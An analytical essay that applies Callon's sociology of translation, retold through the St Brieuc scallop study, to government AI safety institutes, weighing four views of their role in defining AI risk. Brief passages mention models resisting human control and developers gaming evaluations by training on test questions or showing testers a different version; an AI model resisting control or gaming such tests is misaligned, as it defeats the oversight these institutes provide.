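# Government AI safety institutes as obligatory passage points for defining AI risk

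## What an obligatory passage point is, and what the institutes are

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the harm such models could do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Most institutes have no power to regulate, but they may still have a good deal of influence over how governments and companies describe the dangers of AI, because whoever designs the tests helps decide which dangers to test for.

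In the sociology of science, an obligatory passage point is a position that other actors must go through to reach their own goals, because someone has defined the problem in a way that requires it. The French sociologist Michel Callon set out the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), a study of three marine biologists, a fishing community and a shrinking stock of scallops on the north coast of Brittany. Callon uses "translation" to mean the process by which one actor redefines other actors' interests and roles so that they support its own way of stating a problem. The people who run the safety institutes do not describe their work in these terms. Applying the terms to the institutes is an interpretation, and judging whether it fits requires knowing what they meant in Callon's study.

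### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In the 1970s, French boats fished scallops in three places: the Normandy coast, the roadstead of Brest and St Brieuc Bay. The Brest stock almost disappeared because starfish ate the scallops, a series of hard winters cooled the water, and crews dredged all year to meet demand, leaving the scallops no time to reproduce. St Brieuc fared better because its scallops lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer, and customers preferred scallops with coral, so the boats stayed in port for half the year. But production was falling there too, and the fishermen's representatives had begun to worry that their stock would dwindle as Brest's had.

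Scientists and fishing representatives met at a conference in Brest in 1972. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, had come back from a trip to Japan with a report on scallop farming. Japanese growers hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae attached themselves to the collectors, or "anchored", and grew there out of reach of predators. The growers then spread the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in France. The St Brieuc scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one. Biologists had paid it little attention, and the fishermen had seen only the adults they caught in their dredges.

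The researchers were therefore asking a narrow question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors. Callon was interested in how their reports and articles also described the parties the question concerned. According to the researchers, the fishermen were chasing short-term profit but understood their long-term interest, and so would want the bay restocked. Their scientific colleagues knew almost nothing about scallops and would want to know more. The scallops themselves would survive and multiply if they had shelter. Each party, on this description, faced an obstacle. Predators threatened the scallops, the fishermen were on course to ruin themselves, and the colleagues had no observations of the animals in the open sea. To overcome these obstacles, they all had to learn how scallops anchor and recognise that an alliance around that question would benefit them. By proposing to answer it, the three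 researchers put themselves in a position where the other parties had to go through them to get what they wanted.

Callon called this first moment of translation problematisation. An actor defines who the others are and what they want, and in doing so makes itself indispensable to them; Callon treated the two as inseparable. In a note he pointed to the etymology of "problem", an obstacle thrown across someone's path. A problem in his sense arises when somebody connects parties who had little to do with each other and then names the obstacle that blocks them all. The state of knowledge does not produce one by itself.

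So far all this existed only on paper. No fishermen had accepted the role the reports gave them, and no collectors were in the water. The second moment, interessement, is the set of actions and devices that hold others to the roles proposed for them. Callon derived the word from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between. To hold B to a role, A must get between B and others who would define B differently, and weaken B's ties to them. A can use anything from a polite request to force. The researchers held the larvae with towlines carrying fine-netted bags, each containing a support for larvae to settle on. The bags let water through, kept the young scallops from drifting out, and protected them from starfish, currents and dredges. The researchers also held meetings with the fishermen's representatives, where they presented curves of the falling stock and the impressive Japanese results. They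 gave conference papers to their colleagues and reviewed the literature to show how little it contained.

In enrolment, the third moment, the others accept their roles, usually after bargaining that changes those roles. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Four of six towlines worked properly at first. Larvae settled better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and in greater numbers within five metres of the sea floor. Collectors made of straw, broom or vegetable horsehair slowed the larvae's growth because water could not circulate through the packed material. Parasites and other visitors tangled the lines. The researchers moved the collectors and kept making adjustments.

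The researchers struck a different bargain with their colleagues. Some collectors had caught nothing and the counts never reached Japanese levels, so it was unclear how many larvae were enough to show that the species anchors. The colleagues accepted the number as sufficient on the condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had imperfectly predicted the result. The fishermen's representatives asked for nothing. Callon describes them as amused spectators, ready to believe whatever the specialists concluded.

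In the fourth moment, mobilisation, a few spokespersons come to stand for everyone. About a hundred larvae stood for the whole stock on the seabed, a few professional delegates for the fishermen, and the handful of colleagues who read the papers and came to the meetings for the discipline. Callon compared counting larvae to counting votes. The researchers took the collectors to their laboratory at Brest and opened them in front of colleagues, much as officials open ballot boxes in front of scrutineers. They then turned the counts into tables and curves that fitted in a briefcase. In November 1974, at the Oceanographic Centre of Brest, three men could state that *Pecten maximus* anchors and that the fishermen want to restock the bay, and nobody contradicted them.

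When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. They blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, but the first anchorages may also have been accidents. The young scallops from the one good year were growing in a part of the bay protected by a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up without explanation. The researchers' scientific colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations that had agreed to pay grew sceptical too. Callon calls this dissidence, which occurs when enrolled actors stop keeping to their roles or reject those who speak for them. He then asks whether anchorage is an obligatory passage point after all.

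Callon also reports that the case later turned out better. Ten years after the conference, a community of specialists in the scallop had formed and produced certified knowledge about it. The St Brieuc fishermen had become an organised group with privileges to defend, and by 1984 they were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months. Callon credits the alliances of the 1970s with this. So an attempt at translation can lose its founding claim, and its allies for a time, and still leave behind an important arrangement.

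### Four working tests

The four tests that follow are an interpretation of Callon's study, which does not list them. They are needed because his vocabulary fits failure as easily as success. He describes the success of 1974 and the empty nets in the same terms, and says his narrative is no more and no less valid than others. That is reasonable for description, but deciding whether a particular body became an obligatory passage point requires tests that the body could fail.

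1. Do others accept the problem as stated? The colleagues at Brest did, for a price. The fishermen's delegates did too, for nothing, and their agreement turned out to be worth about that much. Evidence of acceptance is therefore better when it cost something, for instance when a company rewrites its own safety rules around a category of risk that an institute put forward. It also has to be the institute's doing. If everyone already saw the problem that way, nobody translated anything.

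2. Can they reach their goals by another route? This is what the word "obligatory" commits one to. The researchers had argued that the road to a good income ran through the restocking programme, and on Christmas Eve the fishermen found a shorter one. Callon later offered two measures of how hard a translation is to reverse, which reappear in *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (2018): how far it has become impossible to return to the point where that translation was one among several, and how far it shapes the translations that come after. Both are matters of degree. For a safety institute, the plainest evidence against would be a company that releases a frontier model without the institute's test and loses nothing by it.

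3. Do they keep to their roles? One good season told the researchers very little. What counts is conduct over time, above all when keeping to the role has become expensive, as it had for fishermen looking at a full reserve in the week when scallops sell best. A company's promise to admit outside testers would face the same strain when a launch date is close and a rival is ahead.

4. Do others accept the spokesperson? An institute that publishes a test result speaks for a model's behaviour, and an institute that represents its country abroad speaks for more than that. The difficulty is that silence looks like consent. Callon remarks in a note that the fishermen did not all actively subscribe to their delegates' position; they merely did not interrupt. So the absence of protest is weak evidence, and an open disavowal is strong evidence the other way.

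An institute can pass one of these tests and fail another. A law could close off every other route without persuading anyone that the problem was well stated, and Callon would still call that a translation, since he counts force among the means of interessement. Or an institute might persuade every company of its view of the danger, even if they all prefer to run the safety tests themselves. The answers may also differ between actors and from year to year, so a single verdict for all institutes at all times would be suspect.

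### Objections to the theory

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer raised an early and influential objection to Callon's account in 1989, in a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley that depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. Callon follows three researchers throughout, and so he finds only their passage point. Star and Griesemer held that everyone in such a story is translating everyone else, and that several passage points can exist at once. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019) repeats the argument that translation often has an "n-way nature", with all the parties starting their own at the same time. The parties may still manage to work together through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens or maps, which mean something different to each group but are similar enough for all of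 them to recognise.

Callon partly answers this objection. He says that interessement takes work only because the researchers' allies are already tied up in other people's definitions of them, and he is open about having chosen to follow one actor. Still, he never tells the story from the fishermen's point of view. The objection remains a useful warning about method, because anyone who starts from the institutes will tend to find that everything passes through them. The second test guards against this only if one also looks for rival passage points, such as the companies' own safety frameworks, private evaluators, intelligence agencies and legislatures. The concept of boundary objects suggests another possibility. A company may read an evaluation as clearance to launch while a ministry reads the same document as intelligence about a threat. Both would then be using the institute's work without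 adopting its problem as their own.

Star returned to the subject in 1991 with a more everyday example. She was allergic to onions, and a hamburger chain that served its standard burger at once made her wait for one without them. She argued that a network that runs smoothly for people who fit its standards can be a burden on those who don't, and that an account told from the network's centre will leave that burden out. Callon does write that to speak for others is first to silence them, but he is referring to actors who have a place in the network. He also deliberately included nobody whom the three researchers had not invoked themselves, which excludes anybody they overlooked. The customers, whose taste for coral had set the fishing calendar and arguably saved the bay, have no part in the anchoring question.

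This seems a real gap, and the four tests have it too. They cover only actors who were named and given a role, so they miss people who never had a role to refuse. For the safety institutes the omission could be large, because a definition of AI risk built around one set of harms gives people who suffer other harms nothing to accept or reject. An analyst has to ask about those people separately.

In 1992, Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to Callon's treatment of the scallops. Callon followed a rule he called generalised symmetry, which requires the observer to describe people and things in the same vocabulary, so the larvae in his study "refuse" and "negotiate" as fishermen do. Collins and Yearley argued that sociologists cannot find out for themselves what scallops do and have to rely on biologists. In their view, a sociologist who makes the scallops part of the explanation therefore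 returns to scientists the authority he set out to examine.

Callon had already defended himself in his notes against the simpler charge that he credits shellfish with intentions. He wrote that the reasons for the scallops' conduct might lie in their genes or in a divine plan, and that all that matters is how the other actors define that conduct. Elsewhere he explained that words like "enrolment" let an observer follow the researchers' struggle with currents and starfish without taking a view on what those forces are. This answers the charge of anthropomorphism but does less to answer Collins and Yearley, because Callon's own knowledge of the larvae came from articles, reports, records of meetings and about twenty interviews with leading participants.

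This problem is milder for the institutes, because companies, ministries and evaluators consist of people who can say for themselves what they want. It remains for AI models, which are in roughly the same position as the larvae. A model's behaviour in a test counts as evidence, and outsiders mostly learn about that behaviour from the people who ran the test. This comparison doesn't require attributing motives to the model or assuming that a symmetrical vocabulary is right for every purpose.

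### What a safety institute is

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI policy at large. They mainly carry out evaluations, on risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and support these with research, standards and international cooperation. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The European Union's AI Office does comparable testing but is also a regulator.

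| Body | Names and dates | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | AI Safety Institute, November 2023; AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT); Cabinet Office under the July 2026 reorganisation |
| United States (CAISI) | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023; Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, autumn 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
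| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, 2022; designated AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
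| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

AISI's place in government is easy to get wrong. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, and the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. A separate AI Taskforce went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same split. The new Office also takes in core Cabinet Office functions, which blurs the line between the two. At the end of November 2026, AISI's website still had DSIT in the footer of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), a letter to Burnham from the institute's directors.

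The American centre has stayed inside NIST through two changes of name, the first of which brought a new mission. The latest name follows the Trump administration's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence", covered in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). On its page for the centre, NIST describes agreements with developers as voluntary and still uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for a recent assessment. The centre's leadership may be moving out of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

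### Earlier uses of the concept

A limited search of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no published study that applies the passage-point concept to the institutes. The existing literature mostly discusses them in policy terms. Araujo and colleagues classify the institutes' functions. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports what participants in an Oxford workshop thought the institutes could do at home and abroad.

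The nearest use of Callon's idea to this one is in *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), which argues that the AI model has come to occupy something like an obligatory passage point. Many people's judgement goes into a model, including that of the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for testing it, and all of it reaches the world through that one artefact. When the model fails, people blame it alone because they cannot see the others who shaped it. Singhal's passage point is therefore an artefact that stores human decisions, while the institutes are closer to Callon's three researchers, who posed a question, built the equipment to answer it and brought the counts back to Brest.

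## Four views of the institutes' role

People who debate the safety institutes often argue about who gets to define the problem and whether anyone can bypass whoever defines it. Callon studied these questions, though people in this debate seldom mention him. Their positions fall roughly into four views.

- The authority view: state institutes now settle which claims about the risks of frontier models count.
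- The permission view: companies hold the decisive position, because testing depends on a consent they can withdraw.
- The exclusion view: the institutes have narrowed "safety" to catastrophes and security threats, and pushed aside harms that are already happening.
- The division-of-labour view: a narrow remit is right, because the gravest risks need state expertise and other bodies can deal with the rest.

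The names and grouping of the four views are an interpretation, and some of the people below hold more than one view. Most of them write about AISI, the oldest institute and, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the only well-resourced one.

### The authority view

In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, described the institute as a technical authority on AI safety. They wanted to bring measurement into a debate that sounded to many people like science fiction. AISI would build tests to check people's worries, such as whether models would help with cyberattacks or resist human control. It tested 16 models in its first year.

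Ilott and Leung also wanted governments to agree on a shared risk framing, meaning a way of stating what could go wrong, for whom, and what would count as evidence of it. If the dangers grow, governments will have to respond quickly. Ilott and Leung argued that governments can do this only if they have agreed beforehand which harms concern them and which methods can detect those harms. AISI was already classifying risks jointly with the American institute. It was also working with companies and other governments on specific thresholds for the capabilities that a summit in Seoul had identified as dangerous.

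The case for giving this job to a state institute rests on three premises:

1. Companies can't be the only judges of their own products. Opinio Juris traces the institutes' purpose to this point: testing inside the companies was not enough for proper oversight, so states needed credible tests from outside.
2. Judging a frontier model takes technical staff of a kind that governments have usually lacked. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding document, held that governments must develop expertise of their own in a field this new and fast. Leung was still worried about the gap in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that the speed of the technology, relative to the governments that have to respond, keeps her up at night.
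3. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which steps defeat real attackers, and governments guard that knowledge closely. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the science secretary, Kyle (2025), listed the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community among AISI's partners.

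Only a state institute has the staff, the independence and the access to classified knowledge, so its findings carry more weight than anyone else's. A company has the staff but lacks independence, and a university may have both but lacks classified knowledge. The institute's access to classified knowledge is the least documented of the three. Ilott and Leung don't mention it, though they do say that AISI withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

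Outside observers have described AISI in much the same way. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says that governments, industry and researchers depend on the institute's evaluations. Its main example is GPT-5, in which AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and takes this as a sign of how much people trust it. AISI itself, in a review of its work in 2025, said that developers keep coming back because of the quality of its tests.

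This is good evidence that companies value the tests. It's weaker evidence that AISI settles which claims count, since a company can fix a weakness without adopting the institute's whole account of the danger. The officials Ilott and Leung also claim less than this view requires. They wrote that AISI's tests are not safety certificates and that the companies are ultimately responsible for their models. Three years on, AISI had considerable influence over what people measure but much less over how much danger is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament and informed by research, to decide which risks society should accept.

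### The permission view

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies data and AI, gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Safety first?* (2024), published a few days before the Seoul summit. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, as well as experts on how sectors such as pharmaceuticals handle safety.

The researchers began from the fact that AISI could test unreleased models only because Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised access. By spring 2024, according to press reports the researchers relied on, three of the four major developers had not given it access to their newest models. Companies that did allow testing set the terms. Testers usually sent prompts through a software interface and could not look at the training data, which made it hard to find dangerous abilities that nobody had thought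 to ask about. AISI also could not stop a release or attach conditions to it. The company therefore decided whether a test took place, how deep it went and what followed from it.

The researchers compared this with the testing of medicines. Drug companies help design the trials of their own products and help choose the measures of success, but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. Frontier AI had no equivalent regulator. They concluded that testing is meaningful only when a public body has the statutory power to refuse approval.

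Even with better access, they doubted what evaluations could show. A developer can train a model on the test questions or pick tests it is likely to pass. A small change to a product can undo the underlying model's safety features, so a company might show AISI one version and sell another. Above all, they argued, safety depends on who uses a system and where, not on the model alone, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it. Andrew Strait, then the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, was milder in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, where he said that current methods give useful insights but the field lacks robust standards.

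The researchers therefore proposed that AISI work with sector regulators to test products in the settings where people use them, perhaps starting with tools the government was piloting. They also proposed that Parliament give AISI and those regulators power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block a release. They noted that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year to run and suggested that industry might pay through fees or levies. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute had changed its proposal somewhat and wanted a dedicated AI regulator. The institute praised AISI's technical capacity as world-class but saw a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

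In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a pitch to the Labour party, Ritchie explains why AI companies might stop cooperating with AISI voluntarily. At present they get a useful service from it for free. As models become more dangerous, cooperation could become less attractive, because a company that AISI has told about a new risk may find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim. A voluntary regime could then work well for years and fail when the country most needed it.

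Ritchie also answers an objection from supporters of the present arrangement. If a regulator existed, companies might tell AISI less, for fear that the regulator would use the information against them. He takes this seriously and proposes keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what they share. He notes that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to existing regulators. His proposal seems reasonable, although it relies on companies trusting the separation when they have the most to hide.

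In September 2026 the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access was restored after 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take it for granted. The episode supports the claim that access is fragile, but it gives less support to the claim that companies hold the decisive position, because the pressure came from a government. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October British ministers tabled a clause for a cyber security bill that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause and foreign companies comply, the main premise of the permission view will no longer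 hold in Britain.

### The exclusion view

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. During the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads the remark as challenging the summit on whose safety it meant.

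Wang's own argument starts from two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counts discrimination and bias as safety problems, while SB 1047, a Californian bill, mainly concerned models that might cause mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang therefore treats "safety" as a boundary object, like Star and Griesemer's specimens and maps. He worries that talk of catastrophe, or of a cold war with China, closes the discussion early and favours particular commercial and political interests. A year earlier, Chen (2023) had warned in *The Siren Song of AI Safety* that the call for "AI safety" might limit both the debate and the available remedies, even when politicians such as Harris stretched the term to cover present harms.

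The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of the technology industry, had made the practical case at the time of the summit. *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* cites a decade of evidence of harm from existing systems, including discrimination, privacy lapses and damage to competition. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws, and saw this as groundwork for dealing with later risks too. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told the government leaders and company executives at Bletchley that they risked further entrenching a handful of private companies.

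A more technical argument comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety belongs to a whole system, including its people and organisations, and that accidents can happen when no single part has failed. For the 737 MAX, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, nobody told the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In their AI example, the developers of a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill somebody was. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much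 care they needed, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Kroll and colleagues regard a model's scores on safety benchmarks as necessary but never sufficient, and they reject framing AI as an existential risk because it draws attention away from harms of this kind.

The combined argument is that "safety" has no settled meaning, so whoever defines it decides whose injuries get attention. Systems in use already cause many injuries, but the institutes mostly test models in isolation, and mostly for dangers such as weapons and loss of control. Governments that rely more on the institutes will therefore see less of the harm people suffer now. The people harmed have no part in the arrangement, much like the customers Callon left out of his account.

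AI Now's later complaint is somewhat different. Its report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) concerns risk thresholds, the levels of risk a society will tolerate. Cold War analysts worked these out for nuclear systems, and the report argues that thresholds for AI need democratic deliberation. In its summary of the report, the AI Now Institute argues that technologists from industry are weakening long-established safety standards, and that an arms-race story and speculation about existential risk help to justify the military's rushed use of AI. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) applied this concern to AISI when it became the AI Security Institute. AI Now's objection was now less that AISI had chosen security than that it might do security badly. Khlaaf welcomed signs that it might investigate the security flaws of military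 AI, but warned that superficial scrutiny could lead to these systems being declared safe too early. She called for evaluation that is insulated from industry partnerships.

The weak point of the exclusion view is that its best texts are about subjects other than the institutes. The 2023 statement was about a summit, Wang's essay was about American policy, and Kroll and colleagues address AI safety research in general. None of them shows that an institute's decisions moved money or attention away from present harms. AISI also began with a broader scope than the view implies. Its founding document called for "sociotechnical" as well as technical expertise, and its first-year tests covered effects on society.

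### The division-of-labour view

In a February 2025 letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle explained AISI's change of name. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Parliament that these had always been the team's priorities. Both documents also cover loss of control. Citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

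The first premise of this view is that assessing such risks requires expertise only the state can bring together. Kyle described scientists from AISI and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory assessing what models can do in fields of science with both civil and military uses. He also described a new team that would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Local councils, employers and hospitals have no comparable expertise and no reason to build it.

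The second premise is that most other harms depend on how a system is used, so the regulator who knows that use is best placed to deal with them. Feryal Clark, a minister in Kyle's department, gave this reason in July 2025 when an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a reply that October, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd named data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply. Equality law, for example, bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether or not they use AI.

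Scarce staff and the speed of change in AI are also reasons given for keeping the institutes' remit narrow. Araujo and colleagues argue that agencies for each sector will handle the broad effects of AI better, but that the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more for Britain's AI testing industry, but they warn it against overstretching its technical staff. British officials had used similar logic for the 2023 summit. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, they limited it to the most advanced general-purpose models and pointed to other international forums where AI was already under discussion.

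On this view, a body with a few urgent tasks, and partners who can help with them, will do more good than one responsible for everything that could go wrong with AI. Leaving a harm out of AISI's remit is therefore not a judgement about how much it matters. Kyle's list includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are happening now, so it doesn't fit the contrast that critics of the institutes sometimes draw between future catastrophes and present harms. Most of the items on it involve somebody who means to do harm. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which it describes as preventing harm in general, from security, which usually involves an adversary. It also calls the change of name a potentially dangerous narrowing. On that reading, the risk of a narrow remit is that accidents and bias get less attention.

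The argument works only if someone else deals with the rest, and the government's statements on this are uneven. On bias, Kyle's letter cited his department's work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, rather than a regulator. Neither the assurance work nor the challenge could order a company to do anything, and the department ceased to exist in July 2026. Clark and Lloyd made the case for regulators months later.

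Another difficulty, according to Ritchie, is that some everyday harms come from the model rather than from the way a business uses it. If a model starts sexual conversations with children, only its developer can properly correct it, and asking a handful of developers once makes more sense than asking thousands of businesses separately. The government had not settled the matter by October 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described it as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

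### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no record of events will end it. But much of it turns on matters of fact:

1. Who defined the problem in 2023? If companies and researchers had already settled on catastrophic misuse and loss of control before any institute existed, then the institutes adopted a definition and did not impose one. That would weaken the authority view, and the exclusion view would need a different culprit.
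2. Could a company refuse testing and lose nothing? The permission view implies that it could. On the authority view, a refusal should cost the company something, such as credibility with customers or the help of government experts.
3. Who can cut off access? The answer may be the companies, or it may be the American government. A law that compels access would change it again.
4. What do the tests measure, and what happens afterwards? The authority view needs cases in which a result changed a company's plans. The exclusion view needs evidence that the tests miss harms that matter.
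5. Which risks did the institutes drop, and did another body with real powers take them up? The exclusion and division-of-labour views give opposite answers to the second half of this question.
6. Did other governments and lawmakers take over the institutes' definition of the danger, or did they arrive at definitions of their own?

Even complete answers would not settle whether the institutes have a legitimate claim to define AI risk. That depends partly on what gives any public body such a claim.

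The authority and division-of-labour views fit together, since AISI can have the last word on a few grave risks because those are the risks it understands. British ministers and officials have relied on both views. A modest form of the permission view is also compatible with them, because people can agree that AISI is the best judge available and that nobody is required to submit to its judgment. The Commons committee thinks highly of AISI's expertise and still lists the lack of statutory access among the gaps. CEPA quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's praise of AISI to support its own case.

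In their strong forms, the authority and permission views contradict each other. If a company can release a model that AISI hasn't tested, and the public, investors and other governments still believe its safety claims, then AISI doesn't settle which claims count. Whether they would believe those claims is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on the company's reputation.

The exclusion view overlaps with the authority view or the permission view, depending on whether critics blame the institutes or the companies. An institute can push a harm aside only if others follow its lead, so critics who blame the institutes have to grant them some of the influence that the authority view claims. Critics who blame the companies see the institutes as working within a definition that suits industry, which is closer to AI Now's position and compatible with the permission view. The Ada Lovelace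 Institute combined the exclusion and permission views early on. Before the Bletchley summit, it argued that narrow, technical definitions of safety would miss many important harms, and a few months later it added that companies controlled the institutes' access.

Versions of the permission view differ in how well they fit a narrow remit. Ritchie would keep AISI as it is, put a regulator for the most powerful models beside it, and leave many everyday uses to existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposal would have had AISI test ordinary products, some of them far from the frontier, which is the kind of breadth Kyle ruled out. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that AI poses real national security risks and that governments should treat them as such, but he wants power over the response spread between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature,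 and between government and third parties. That would keep the security focus and meet part of AI Now's demand for democratic control.

Proponents of the exclusion and division-of-labour views agree that AISI's remit is narrow but disagree about whether this does damage. If regulators with adequate powers do cover bias and consumer harm, much of the exclusion complaint no longer applies, leaving the objections about attention and money. If they don't, the division-of-labour view fails by its own standard. Neither outcome would settle the matter for Kroll and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can divide safety up in this way. If one body tests a model for weapons risks and another checks it for bias, the model may still do harm in a hospital through a combination of factors that neither body was responsible for examining.

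## Who defined the problem in 2023?

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI that November. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from very large data sets and can then do many kinds of task. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money mainly as an investment in growth. The Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for these models and on bringing them into public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that people and businesses would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

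Seven weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), described the same £100 million as money for safety research. He told a technology industry audience that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He announced no new money for the Taskforce, but its purpose had changed. The events of those seven weeks are the best evidence of who changed it.

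### From April to June

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. The statement contains nothing about access to the companies' models.

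Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave a fuller account in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. TIME reports that he also got each of them to agree to let the Taskforce test new models before release.

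The declaration was presumably the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among them, and also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to open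 up discussion.

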